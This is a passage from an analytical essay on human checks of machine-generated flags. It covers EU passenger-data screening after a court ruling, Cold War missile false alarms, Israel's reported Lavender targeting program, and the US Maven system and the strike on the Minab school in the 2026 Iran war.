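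The reply is much weaker on discrimination. If a network flagged Muslims with unusual bookings and ignored equally unusual bookings by other people, each flagged record would still look suspicious on its facts, so a reviewer checking records one at a time would never notice the bias. An auditor could detect it by comparing how often the network flagged different groups, without knowing how the network worked. But the directive forbids units to process data that reveal religion or ethnic origin, and national authorities told the Commission that their systems block or delete such data. A unit could compare nationalities instead, as a rough substitute. When units cannot use the data needed for a statistical test, criteria that a person can read may be the most practical way to check for bias.

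Insisting on readable criteria could reduce accuracy. In an invented example, written criteria are right about one flag in five and an opaque network about one in two. To find 100 offenders, the criteria would flag 500 people, 400 of them innocent, while the network would flag 200, 100 of them innocent. The Court wants units to flag as few innocent people as possible, yet in this example its ruling would quadruple the number. Units would find it hard to establish that a network was so much better, because they seldom learn whether a passenger they let through was a trafficker, and a network's advantage on past cases might not last once traffickers changed their routes.

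### What authorities owe a selected passenger

The Court held that passengers have a claim to reasons, even though a review that reaches the right answer may be enough for the police. Its argument was roughly that analysing the data of everyone who flies, without any prior suspicion, seriously interferes with privacy even if nothing further happens. This interference is lawful only within strict limits, so people must be able to ask a court whether the authorities have kept to them. Passengers need some idea of how the selection worked to decide sensibly whether to sue, and a judge needs to see the grounds to rule on it. There must therefore be grounds that people can understand.

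In a separate post on Verfassungsblog, Brouwer (2023) interprets the Court as wanting decisions to be transparent so that people could decide whether to appeal, not only so that they could argue their case once they had.

The Court did not require authorities to publish their criteria. While they are handling a case, they may keep the criteria from the passenger, as long as the passenger can understand how the criteria and the programs work. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where there is a threat to State security.

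A secret reason can therefore be acceptable if a judge can examine it. A judge cannot examine the reason for a match made by a network that nobody can interpret. Most Stellarwind tips would have met this requirement, but most face matches would not.

An official may read a passenger's booking record for two minutes and then close it. It is debatable whether so brief an intrusion creates a right to reasons. The compromise treats it as a mistake that does little harm. The Court counted the analysis itself as part of the harm, and the number of people affected gives that view some weight. But the authorities that act on matches have the duty to make the system understandable to the passenger. Someone whose match the unit drops may never learn of it, and so has little practical use for a remedy.

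A lottery is a harder case for the Court's argument. If customs officers search the bags of one traveller in a hundred, chosen at random, nothing about the traveller explains the choice, yet few people would call it unfair. The officers can describe the procedure, and anyone can see that it treats travellers alike. This suggests that authorities owe people an account of how they were selected, which need not include evidence against them. An opaque network might one day meet that standard through thorough public testing for bias, though the limits on sensitive data would make such testing hard in Europe.

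### Changes since the judgment

After the ruling, governments argued mainly about which flights they could cover. The Court had said that a state may apply the system only to selected flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat. It had also ruled out keeping every passenger's data for five years. The Czech government, which then chaired meetings of EU ministers, saw "strong operational reasons" to keep covering flights within the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. A Commission official later told members of the European Parliament that states were complying at different rates, and that Belgium could "in principle" no longer keep its existing law (Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*).

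Nearly three years after the judgment, the EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) urged legislatures to amend their national laws as soon as possible. It also said that before a unit runs its assessment, and not only at the review, it should have facts and evidence for targeting travellers that could support a reasonable suspicion, and that an officer's subjective expectation is not enough. Applying this to each individual passenger would defeat the system's purpose, which is partly to find people whom nobody yet suspects. The requirement makes more sense if it means that units must have evidence for their criteria.

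Germany is an example of how uneven the changes have been. In 2025 its system automatically deleted about 586 million records after six months and kept about 400,000 with the identifying details masked, rather than storing everyone's data for five years. But it still processed all incoming routes from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones, which the government says it selects by assessing risk. The EDPB accepts very broad coverage if a state has assessed each flight individually and reviews its choices regularly. The German system covered 125.7 million passengers in 2023, according to heise online's *BKA*, and 176.9 million in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once.

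The ban on self-learning software probably required less change, because the criteria authorities described to the Commission in 2020 were already written indicators. Better data may do more to reduce false matches. Two EU regulations will require airlines to send passport data collected at check-in through a central router. This data normally includes the passenger's date of birth, which booking records often lack. The German government said in June 2026 that the router was not yet operating.

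The exchange of booking records is expanding. Teige (2026) reports in *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection* that an agreement that took effect on 1 December 2026 lets Iceland obtain these records from all airlines flying there from the EU, including some that had doubted their authority to share them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Passenger information units would find it hard to claim this exemption because they also look for drug traffickers and other criminals. Even if they could, the limits in the judgment would still apply, since they come from the passenger data directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The exemption matters more for an intelligence service that runs an opaque system on its own data solely for national security. The AI Act would not apply to that system, and the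 Court's ban concerned only the units' assessment of passengers. Intelligence services can also request passenger records, and in 2025 the German unit answered 77 requests from the country's domestic and foreign services. However, the directive allows the authorities that receive these records to use them only against terrorism and serious crime.

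## Staged responses to missile warnings

American officers watching for a Soviet nuclear attack during the Cold War had only minutes to check an alarm, whereas European passenger information units receive booking records a day or two before a flight and have time to check a match. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner. The United States therefore responded in stages. Officers could take minor precautions in response to an alarm that nobody could yet explain, but more senior people had to be involved before anyone took more serious steps.

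### The warning conferences

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated several false alarms and described the warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors, and radars then tracked the missiles. Both sent their readings to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's, an alternate in Maryland, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the newest radar for detecting submarine missiles, so an officer at SAC could compare two displays of a submarine attack.

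Other sources of heat, in the atmosphere and on the ground, can resemble a missile launch in satellite data. The detectors had to be sensitive enough to catch every missile, so they produced many signals that somebody had to evaluate. The table gives the number of conferences at each stage from January 1979 through June 1980.

| Stage | Who took part | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | Duty officers at the four posts | Evaluate signals that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
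| Missile display conference on a possible threat | The same officers | Decide whether a detection threatened North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine the nature of the threat and order first steps to help forces survive | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | Decide how to respond to an attack | 0 |

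Officers held about seven display conferences a day, and about one in 26 concerned a possible threat. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), written that day, says the alarm did not reach that level.

The last two stages were closer together than the table suggests. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released a White House procedure from 1977. Under that procedure, the only White House participant in a threat assessment conference was a duty officer. But if NORAD rated its confidence in the warning as medium or high, the participants moved immediately to a missile attack conference, where the senior participant could ask for the president.

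SAC also had its own procedure, under which its duty controller could order bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines without waiting for a conference. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

### A test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live displays. Brown described what followed in a memo. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it for the president in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979).

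NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the readings arriving directly from the sensors did not match the display. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, whose participants judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way, although the test data had run for only three.

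By then the military had taken some precautions. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though neither the president nor the defence secretary was aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

Nobody established exactly how the test data had reached the live system. Brown wrote that month that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

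### A faulty chip

The false alarms of 1980 came from equipment that formatted NORAD's messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts an attack message with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display stayed clear because it received its data by another route, and the staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

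On 28 May the error put 2,020 missiles on SAC's display and 9,000 on the one in Maryland. It lasted only a few seconds, and nobody raised an alert. The error returned in the early hours of 3 June. The analyst Pavel Podvig pieced together the sequence from declassified documents for the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The documents disagree in places, so some of the times are approximate.

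| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | With SAC's display clear, crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
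| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; soon a display shows 220 missiles that have already hit |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

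Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The posts reached this conclusion before anyone knew about the chip.

The next escalation is harder to understand. The senators say the Pentagon officer called the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident", so that everyone would know there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation far too generous, since the officer could have ended the alarm much earlier. Pacific Command launched its command aircraft in response, because its practice was to do so for any threat assessment conference. By the senators' account, the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

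Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and succeeded. The displays showed 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 in Maryland. Within about two minutes, SAC's crews were again starting their engines and the Pentagon had called a display conference. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended about four minutes after the first false number appeared. SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

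### What kept the stages apart

Officers had decided most of their precautions in advance. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, without judging how likely the attack was. This saved time and kept a frightened officer from inventing a more drastic response. But he would also alert the force on evidence he could have dismissed after a moment's thought.

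That was acceptable because the crews could reverse the first steps by switching off their engines. Starting the engines used some fuel and deprived the crews of a night's sleep, but in a real attack it might have saved the bombers, so by the earlier calculation even a minute chance of attack justified it. The precautions also made decisions at the higher stages less urgent, because a president whose bombers can escape has less reason to order retaliation before the facts are clear.

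A second type of sensor gave the officers a check that did not depend on the first. A hot patch of ground can cause a false satellite warning, but it produces no radar track. As an invented example, suppose satellites wrongly report a threatening launch 80 times a year and radars do so twice. Officers treat two reports as agreeing if they come within ten minutes of each other. If the errors are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 160 years. The face match and the line-up in Robert Williams's case were not independent in this way.

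The alarm of 3 October 1979 comes closest to the problem of an unexplained detection, because officers ended it safely without knowing its cause. A radar in Oregon reported that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described picking up the phone at four in the morning, hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system", and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brown and Brzezinski but held back, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Two days later, according to Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, investigators still did not know the cause, and a falling Soviet space object had come to look less likely. Hart and Goldwater later blamed a rocket body about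 to fall out of orbit.

A second sensor helps less when a real missile launch is not an attack. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Soviet forces launched missiles in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began. The conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. More sensors would have confirmed the launch, but the officers had to wait to learn where the missile was going.

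After the chip failures, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required the check for the lower stages too. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, they ordered commanders in June 1980 not to move forces or raise their readiness on a computer-generated warning unless data directly from a sensor confirmed it. SAC's duty officer now had to compare the two displays under most conditions before alerting the crews. NORAD added a screen showing what it was sending and stopped using attack messages to test its lines. The senators also wanted to keep the command that judged whether an attack was under way separate from the one that would respond.

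### The case against optimism

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. They reasoned that people had caught the machines' mistakes, so "in a real sense the total system worked properly". GAO was more concerned, writing in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later, it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

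The senators' argument about June 1980 is the stronger one if the question is whether anyone was about to launch missiles. No missile attack conference took place, and the officers watching the sensors never believed in the attack. But the argument covers only what Americans might have done, and the Soviet Union was watching the precautions too. After press reports of the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning system and respond with an alert of their own, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good. SAC could switch its engines off again, but it could not reverse whatever the Soviet Union had done in the meantime. A full account of the drawbacks of starting the engines has to include the risk of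 a Soviet response, which nobody could measure.

People also stopped basing precautions on the evidence. On 6 June, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft even though NORAD was trying to produce the very error that caused the warning. Podvig attributes this to procedures built on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute. Operators had a checklist for an attack but none for a display they did not trust and could not explain. In his view, having a human in the loop guarantees little if that person works from such a checklist.

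Luck also helped. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that tension between the two countries was low in November 1979, so officers were sceptical from the start. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that a crisis, or a Soviet missile test at the wrong moment, could have led to a worse outcome. The senators' counts allow a rough estimate of the second danger. Sensors produced 69 possibly threatening detections in the first half of 1980. If these were spread evenly, the chance that one would fall within the 33-minute alarm of 3 June was a little under 1%. That is small for a single alarm, but uncomfortable because a real detection at that moment might seem to confirm a false attack.

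It was also lucky that the chip wrote random 2s, because the nonsensical output helped the officers recognise the error. The November test scenario was much more convincing because someone had designed it to resemble an attack.

News of an alarm could also reach senior officials outside the conferences. In a memoir that the Archive quotes, Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the country had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the calls to 9 November, but Podvig connects them with 3 June, when the alarm did begin at about that hour. The story is second-hand, but if it is even roughly right, a man with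 direct access to the president believed for several minutes in an attack that the command posts had already dismissed.

The last stage, launching missiles, was the most dangerous because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. In the late 1970s the United States added to its war plan an option to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. That decision would have had to rest on sensor data alone, with no time for better evidence. In a memo from the autumn of 1979, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom opposed launching quickly on electronic warning because he did not think the warning systems were good enough. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, proposed that the president should be able to order a delayed response during an attack. The president would then not have to choose between firing at once on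 a warning that might be false and risking no response at all. This would work only if enough of the forces and their communications survived to carry out the order.

### Adding an AI detector

American officials have tended to rule out AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Podvig quotes Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, as saying that AI should have no part in deciding whether to fire a nuclear weapon. That position leaves room for AI in the displays that inform the decision. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Biden administration's plans to modernise nuclear command and control potentially included machine learning, despite objections from some experts.

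An AI detector would fit well in the first stage of the Cold War warning system. Software already compared each heat signature with earlier ones from Soviet missiles, and a neural network could do this with fewer false signals. The duty officers would not need to know why it had flagged a flash, because radar would check it a few minutes later. If the network were also faster, they would have more time to think.

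A program that combined all the sensors into one assessment would be much riskier. Podvig imagines SAC's false numbers replaced by a situation screen from a sophisticated algorithm, and warns that a call to NORAD might settle nothing if NORAD did not know how the program had produced the screen. But NORAD could not explain SAC's display on 3 June either, and it could still say that the display was wrong because it had the sensor readings. Officers could probably manage with an unexplained assessment as long as they could see those readings separately and had the authority to trust them over the assessment. They would lose this check if they could see the readings only through the program, or if one network interpreted both the satellite and the radar data and made related mistakes in both.

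Mistakes by such a program might also be harder to recognise than random 2s. No country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the program largely on simulations. It might well have reported an attack with high confidence if shown the test scenario of 9 November 1979, because it would have been trained to detect just such scenarios. Its developers could measure how often it raised false alarms, since ordinary launches and odd sources of heat would test it every day, but not how often a high score meant a real attack. Yet under the 1977 rules, a rating of medium or high was enough to move from a threat assessment to a missile attack conference.

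## Machine-suggested targets in Gaza and Iran

The officers who watched for Soviet missiles had minutes to check an alarm, and none of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached the last stage. Israeli and American forces had more time to check most of what they attacked in Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026. Yet Israeli intelligence officers have described spending about 20 seconds on each person software had marked, and American forces hit a school that their target database still listed as a naval facility.

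### How Lavender reportedly chose people

The account of the 20 seconds comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war that began after Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023.

They described a program, Lavender, that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then searched the population for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind and gives examples of the characteristics it could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The commander wrote that people choose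 the first characteristics and that the machine identifies others itself over time.

In earlier wars the Israeli army had attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find the house and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army decided it could attack any member of the armed wings at home. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it had no list of them. Lavender supplied one, marking 37,000 people at its peak.

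An officer might have been able to work out roughly why Lavender had marked someone by checking the intercepted messages and phone records, but the six officers said the army did not require anyone to do this. Unlike Stellarwind tips or face matches, Lavender's markings were unexplained at least partly because the army had decided that looking for the explanation took too long.

### The sample behind the 90%

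Officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool for about the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said that because of this result, the army approved Lavender's lists for general use and told them to treat a marking more or less as an order.

A random sample of several hundred is a fairly good test. With 300 cases, the true figure would probably lie within three or four percentage points of 90%. By comparison, more than four years passed before the FBI sampled its Stellarwind tips. But the army seems to have relied on the 90% figure in conditions that the sample did not cover.

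Lavender's users could change the rating at which a person became a target. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that the machine then sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers. As a hypothetical example, suppose the sample came from the 10,000 people with the highest ratings, of whom 9,000 were militants. If the army lowers the threshold to add 10,000 more people, and half of those are militants, the precision of the whole list falls from 90% to 70% and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 1,000 to 6,000. The army would have to draw a new sample to detect the change.

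The sample check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, some of the 90% were civilians too.

One officer defended the arrangement by saying that a junior militant did not justify an investigator's time. But by the earlier calculation for acting on a tip, a less valuable target requires higher precision, because there is less benefit to weigh against the harm to someone wrongly marked. A check also spares the same innocent people whether the army is looking for a commander or a recruit. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so a strike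 on someone wrongly marked could kill a family without killing the man the army wanted.

B. made a better argument when he said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Human judgment in those weeks may well have been poor. But the army has not published an error rate for its officers' own identifications, so nobody outside the army can compare their accuracy with the statistical method's.

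### What a reviewer could catch in 20 seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each marked person, dealt with dozens a day, and contributed "zero added value as a human". He listened for a man's voice, because the armed wings have no women and a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. If he heard a man, the strike could go ahead once someone had estimated the civilian deaths.

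The voice was real evidence, but checking it could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman marked in error. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Those men would all have passed the check. If 100 of every 1,000 marked people were wrongly marked and 20 of those 100 were women (the 20 is invented), the check would lower the share of errors from 10% to about 8%.

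Lack of time does not fully explain why the check was so short. Fifty checks of 20 seconds take about 17 minutes, a small part of a shift, though B. presumably had other work. Investigating each of the 37,000 people for an hour would have taken 100 analysts 37 ten-hour days. That is a lot of work in wartime, and an hour would not have settled every case, but an army that considered the check essential could have found the analysts or attacked fewer targets. B. said that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. Another officer once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

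That tracking system also caused errors. One program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person came home, and other software estimated how many civilians were in the building. The magazine reports that on several occasions the target was not inside when the bombs fell, because nobody had verified the information in real time. If the marking, the alert and the civilian estimate were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

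The officers' accounts don't fully agree on dates. Several said that general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, but one said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another recalled the target list growing to tens of thousands some weeks later. These dates affect how many people the army attacked after a 20-second check.

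### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected most of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources about members of armed groups, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. Under IDF directives, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition, and commanders must assess the expected civilian harm strike by strike. The IDF also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

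The IDF and the officers place Lavender's output on different tiers. According to the IDF, a Lavender record is at most a lead (tier 3), and someone must find separate evidence before it can contribute to an attack. According to the officers, Lavender's output started at about that level and moved up to tier 6, action against a person, as soon as the sample results came back.

The two sides may disagree partly because one is describing rules and the other practice. American police departments had a rule against arresting people on a face match alone, and many made such arrests anyway. An IDF directive could likewise require an independent examination while staff in a targeting room counted 20 seconds of listening as one. This would not explain the IDF's denial that it had a predictive system. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, "Col. Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University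 about a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that users ranked the results and set a threshold, that Israel had first used the tool in May 2021, and that people made the decisions.

Col. Yoav's lecture is strong evidence that Israel had such a scoring tool. The evidence about how officers used it in 2023 is weaker because it comes from a few unnamed people who spoke to journalists. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to a military more interested in speed than accuracy. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), from the law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli tools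 and found that they depend on faulty data and inexact approximations. Records of how long reviewers spent on each person, and how many they rejected, would settle much of the dispute. The IDF has not published a rejection rate for Lavender, although the European Commission has published one for passenger data.

### The duty to verify

The law of war requires follow-up before an attack. Under Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. If they are in doubt, the protocol requires them to presume that a person is a civilian and that a school is not in military use. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but both accept that they must take feasible precautions.

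The duty to verify a target does not require anyone to explain how a machine reached its output. An officer who watches a man flagged by the machine load a rocket launcher has verified the target, whatever the machine's rating was based on. The law also does not set an acceptable error rate. It allows for honest mistakes by commanders, and lawyers judge them on the information reasonably available at the time.

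An officer's duty is to do everything feasible to check the particular person, however accurate the list is on average. If available phone records would have shown in ten minutes that a teenager now had the phone, an officer who did not check them had not done everything feasible. This weakens the argument that a list that is right 90% of the time is good enough because commanders have always relied on informants who were right less often.

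What is "feasible" depends on circumstances, including urgency. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds to check a target, but an army can less easily claim urgency when it attacks a man asleep at home, on a night it has chosen, as one of tens of thousands of targets. If an army could shorten the required check by deciding to attack more people per day, the duty would be weakest in the largest bombing campaigns.

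### Maven and the campaign in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that in the first 24 hours they killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck more than 1,000 targets. That is about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

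The American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage, and NGA's image-analysis program has the same origin. The present system does much more. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the sequence:

1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
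2. Commanders ask for targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, and the system lists them in order of importance.
3. For a chosen target, it proposes the unit best placed to attack, the weapons and the route.
4. After the strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

Accounts differ on how much of this involved a language model. Klare writes that Maven has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, and that together they can generate and rank target lists. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, summarising documents, and says the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on its lists. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

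Officials have said much less about AI's role than the press has. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) and *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (a 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus) repeat some of the larger claims from news reports.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House |
| AI tools sift data in seconds, so that leaders can decide faster | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command |
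| Maven takes users from identifying a target to attacking it in one system | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer |
| Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Press reports, according to The Decoder |
| Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes | Foreign Policy In Focus, with a link to Reuters |

"Supported" could mean that Maven found the target, or that an officer used it to pick a bomb for a target that analysts had found in 2010. None of these claims includes the number of suggestions that officers rejected. The only public accuracy figures were published in 2024, and the 2026 version of Maven may be far better. According to the Pentagon data, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the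 time.

A target that Maven suggests is a tier 3 hypothesis until an officer orders the attack. The compromise would allow the suggestion but require evidence before the order. Stanley told a Palantir conference that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and now go from target to attack in one, by clicking on a screen. The old process was slow, but moving between systems gave several people a chance to ask what a target was. After the false missile alarms, two senators wanted to keep judging separate from responding. Maven makes that harder unless someone builds the separation into the software.

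### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the pharmacy beside it, killing at least 157 people. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, has identified all of them by name, and 123 were children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials had earlier reported 168 deaths, but in April the local prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children.

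The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

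The military reportedly used outdated images, but the building's old label in the database probably contributed more to the error. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared. A reviewer could therefore have seen the fence in them. But the database called the building a naval facility, and a fence around a naval facility would not have seemed unusual.

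It is still unclear whether AI contributed. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying the compound had probably come from a list Central Command had built over decades. Klare, however, describes a preliminary military assessment in which the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and O'Connor wrote in late November that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about whether AI had played a role to Central Command, which declined to comment.

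These accounts can all be true because they address different questions. Fairly consistent evidence indicates that the false belief about the building came from people and was years old, but software may still have put the entry on the first day's list or ranked it highly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the debate has focused too narrowly on whether an AI system mistook the school for a military site, when the larger danger is that such systems amplify existing failures. Minab would be an example if Maven drew on the old entry, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

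The compromise would not have prevented this strike, because it restricts unexplained machine detections and the entry for Minab was a human judgment that had once been correct. But an officer who read the entry in 2026 was in much the same position as someone with an unexplained detection, because the words "naval facility" did not show who had decided this, when, or on what evidence.

### Optional vetting and a note nobody read

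The United States had checks that could have caught the error. The New York Times (2026) explained that intelligence officers are expected to use imagery or data from NGA to update and verify old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if anything had seemed wrong. However, reviewers who trust the label have no reason to request that comparison.

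A third, optional check, called target vetting, examines whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it requested vetting for Minab remains unclear.

A rule could require vetting for every fixed target and leave it optional for moving ones. The usual argument for making vetting optional is that a target may escape while analysts work, which applies to targets such as a missile launcher on a truck. The building in Minab, however, had stood in the same place for years, and the United States chose the date of the attack. If vetting took an hour per target, 50 analysts could have vetted 1,000 targets in two ten-hour days.

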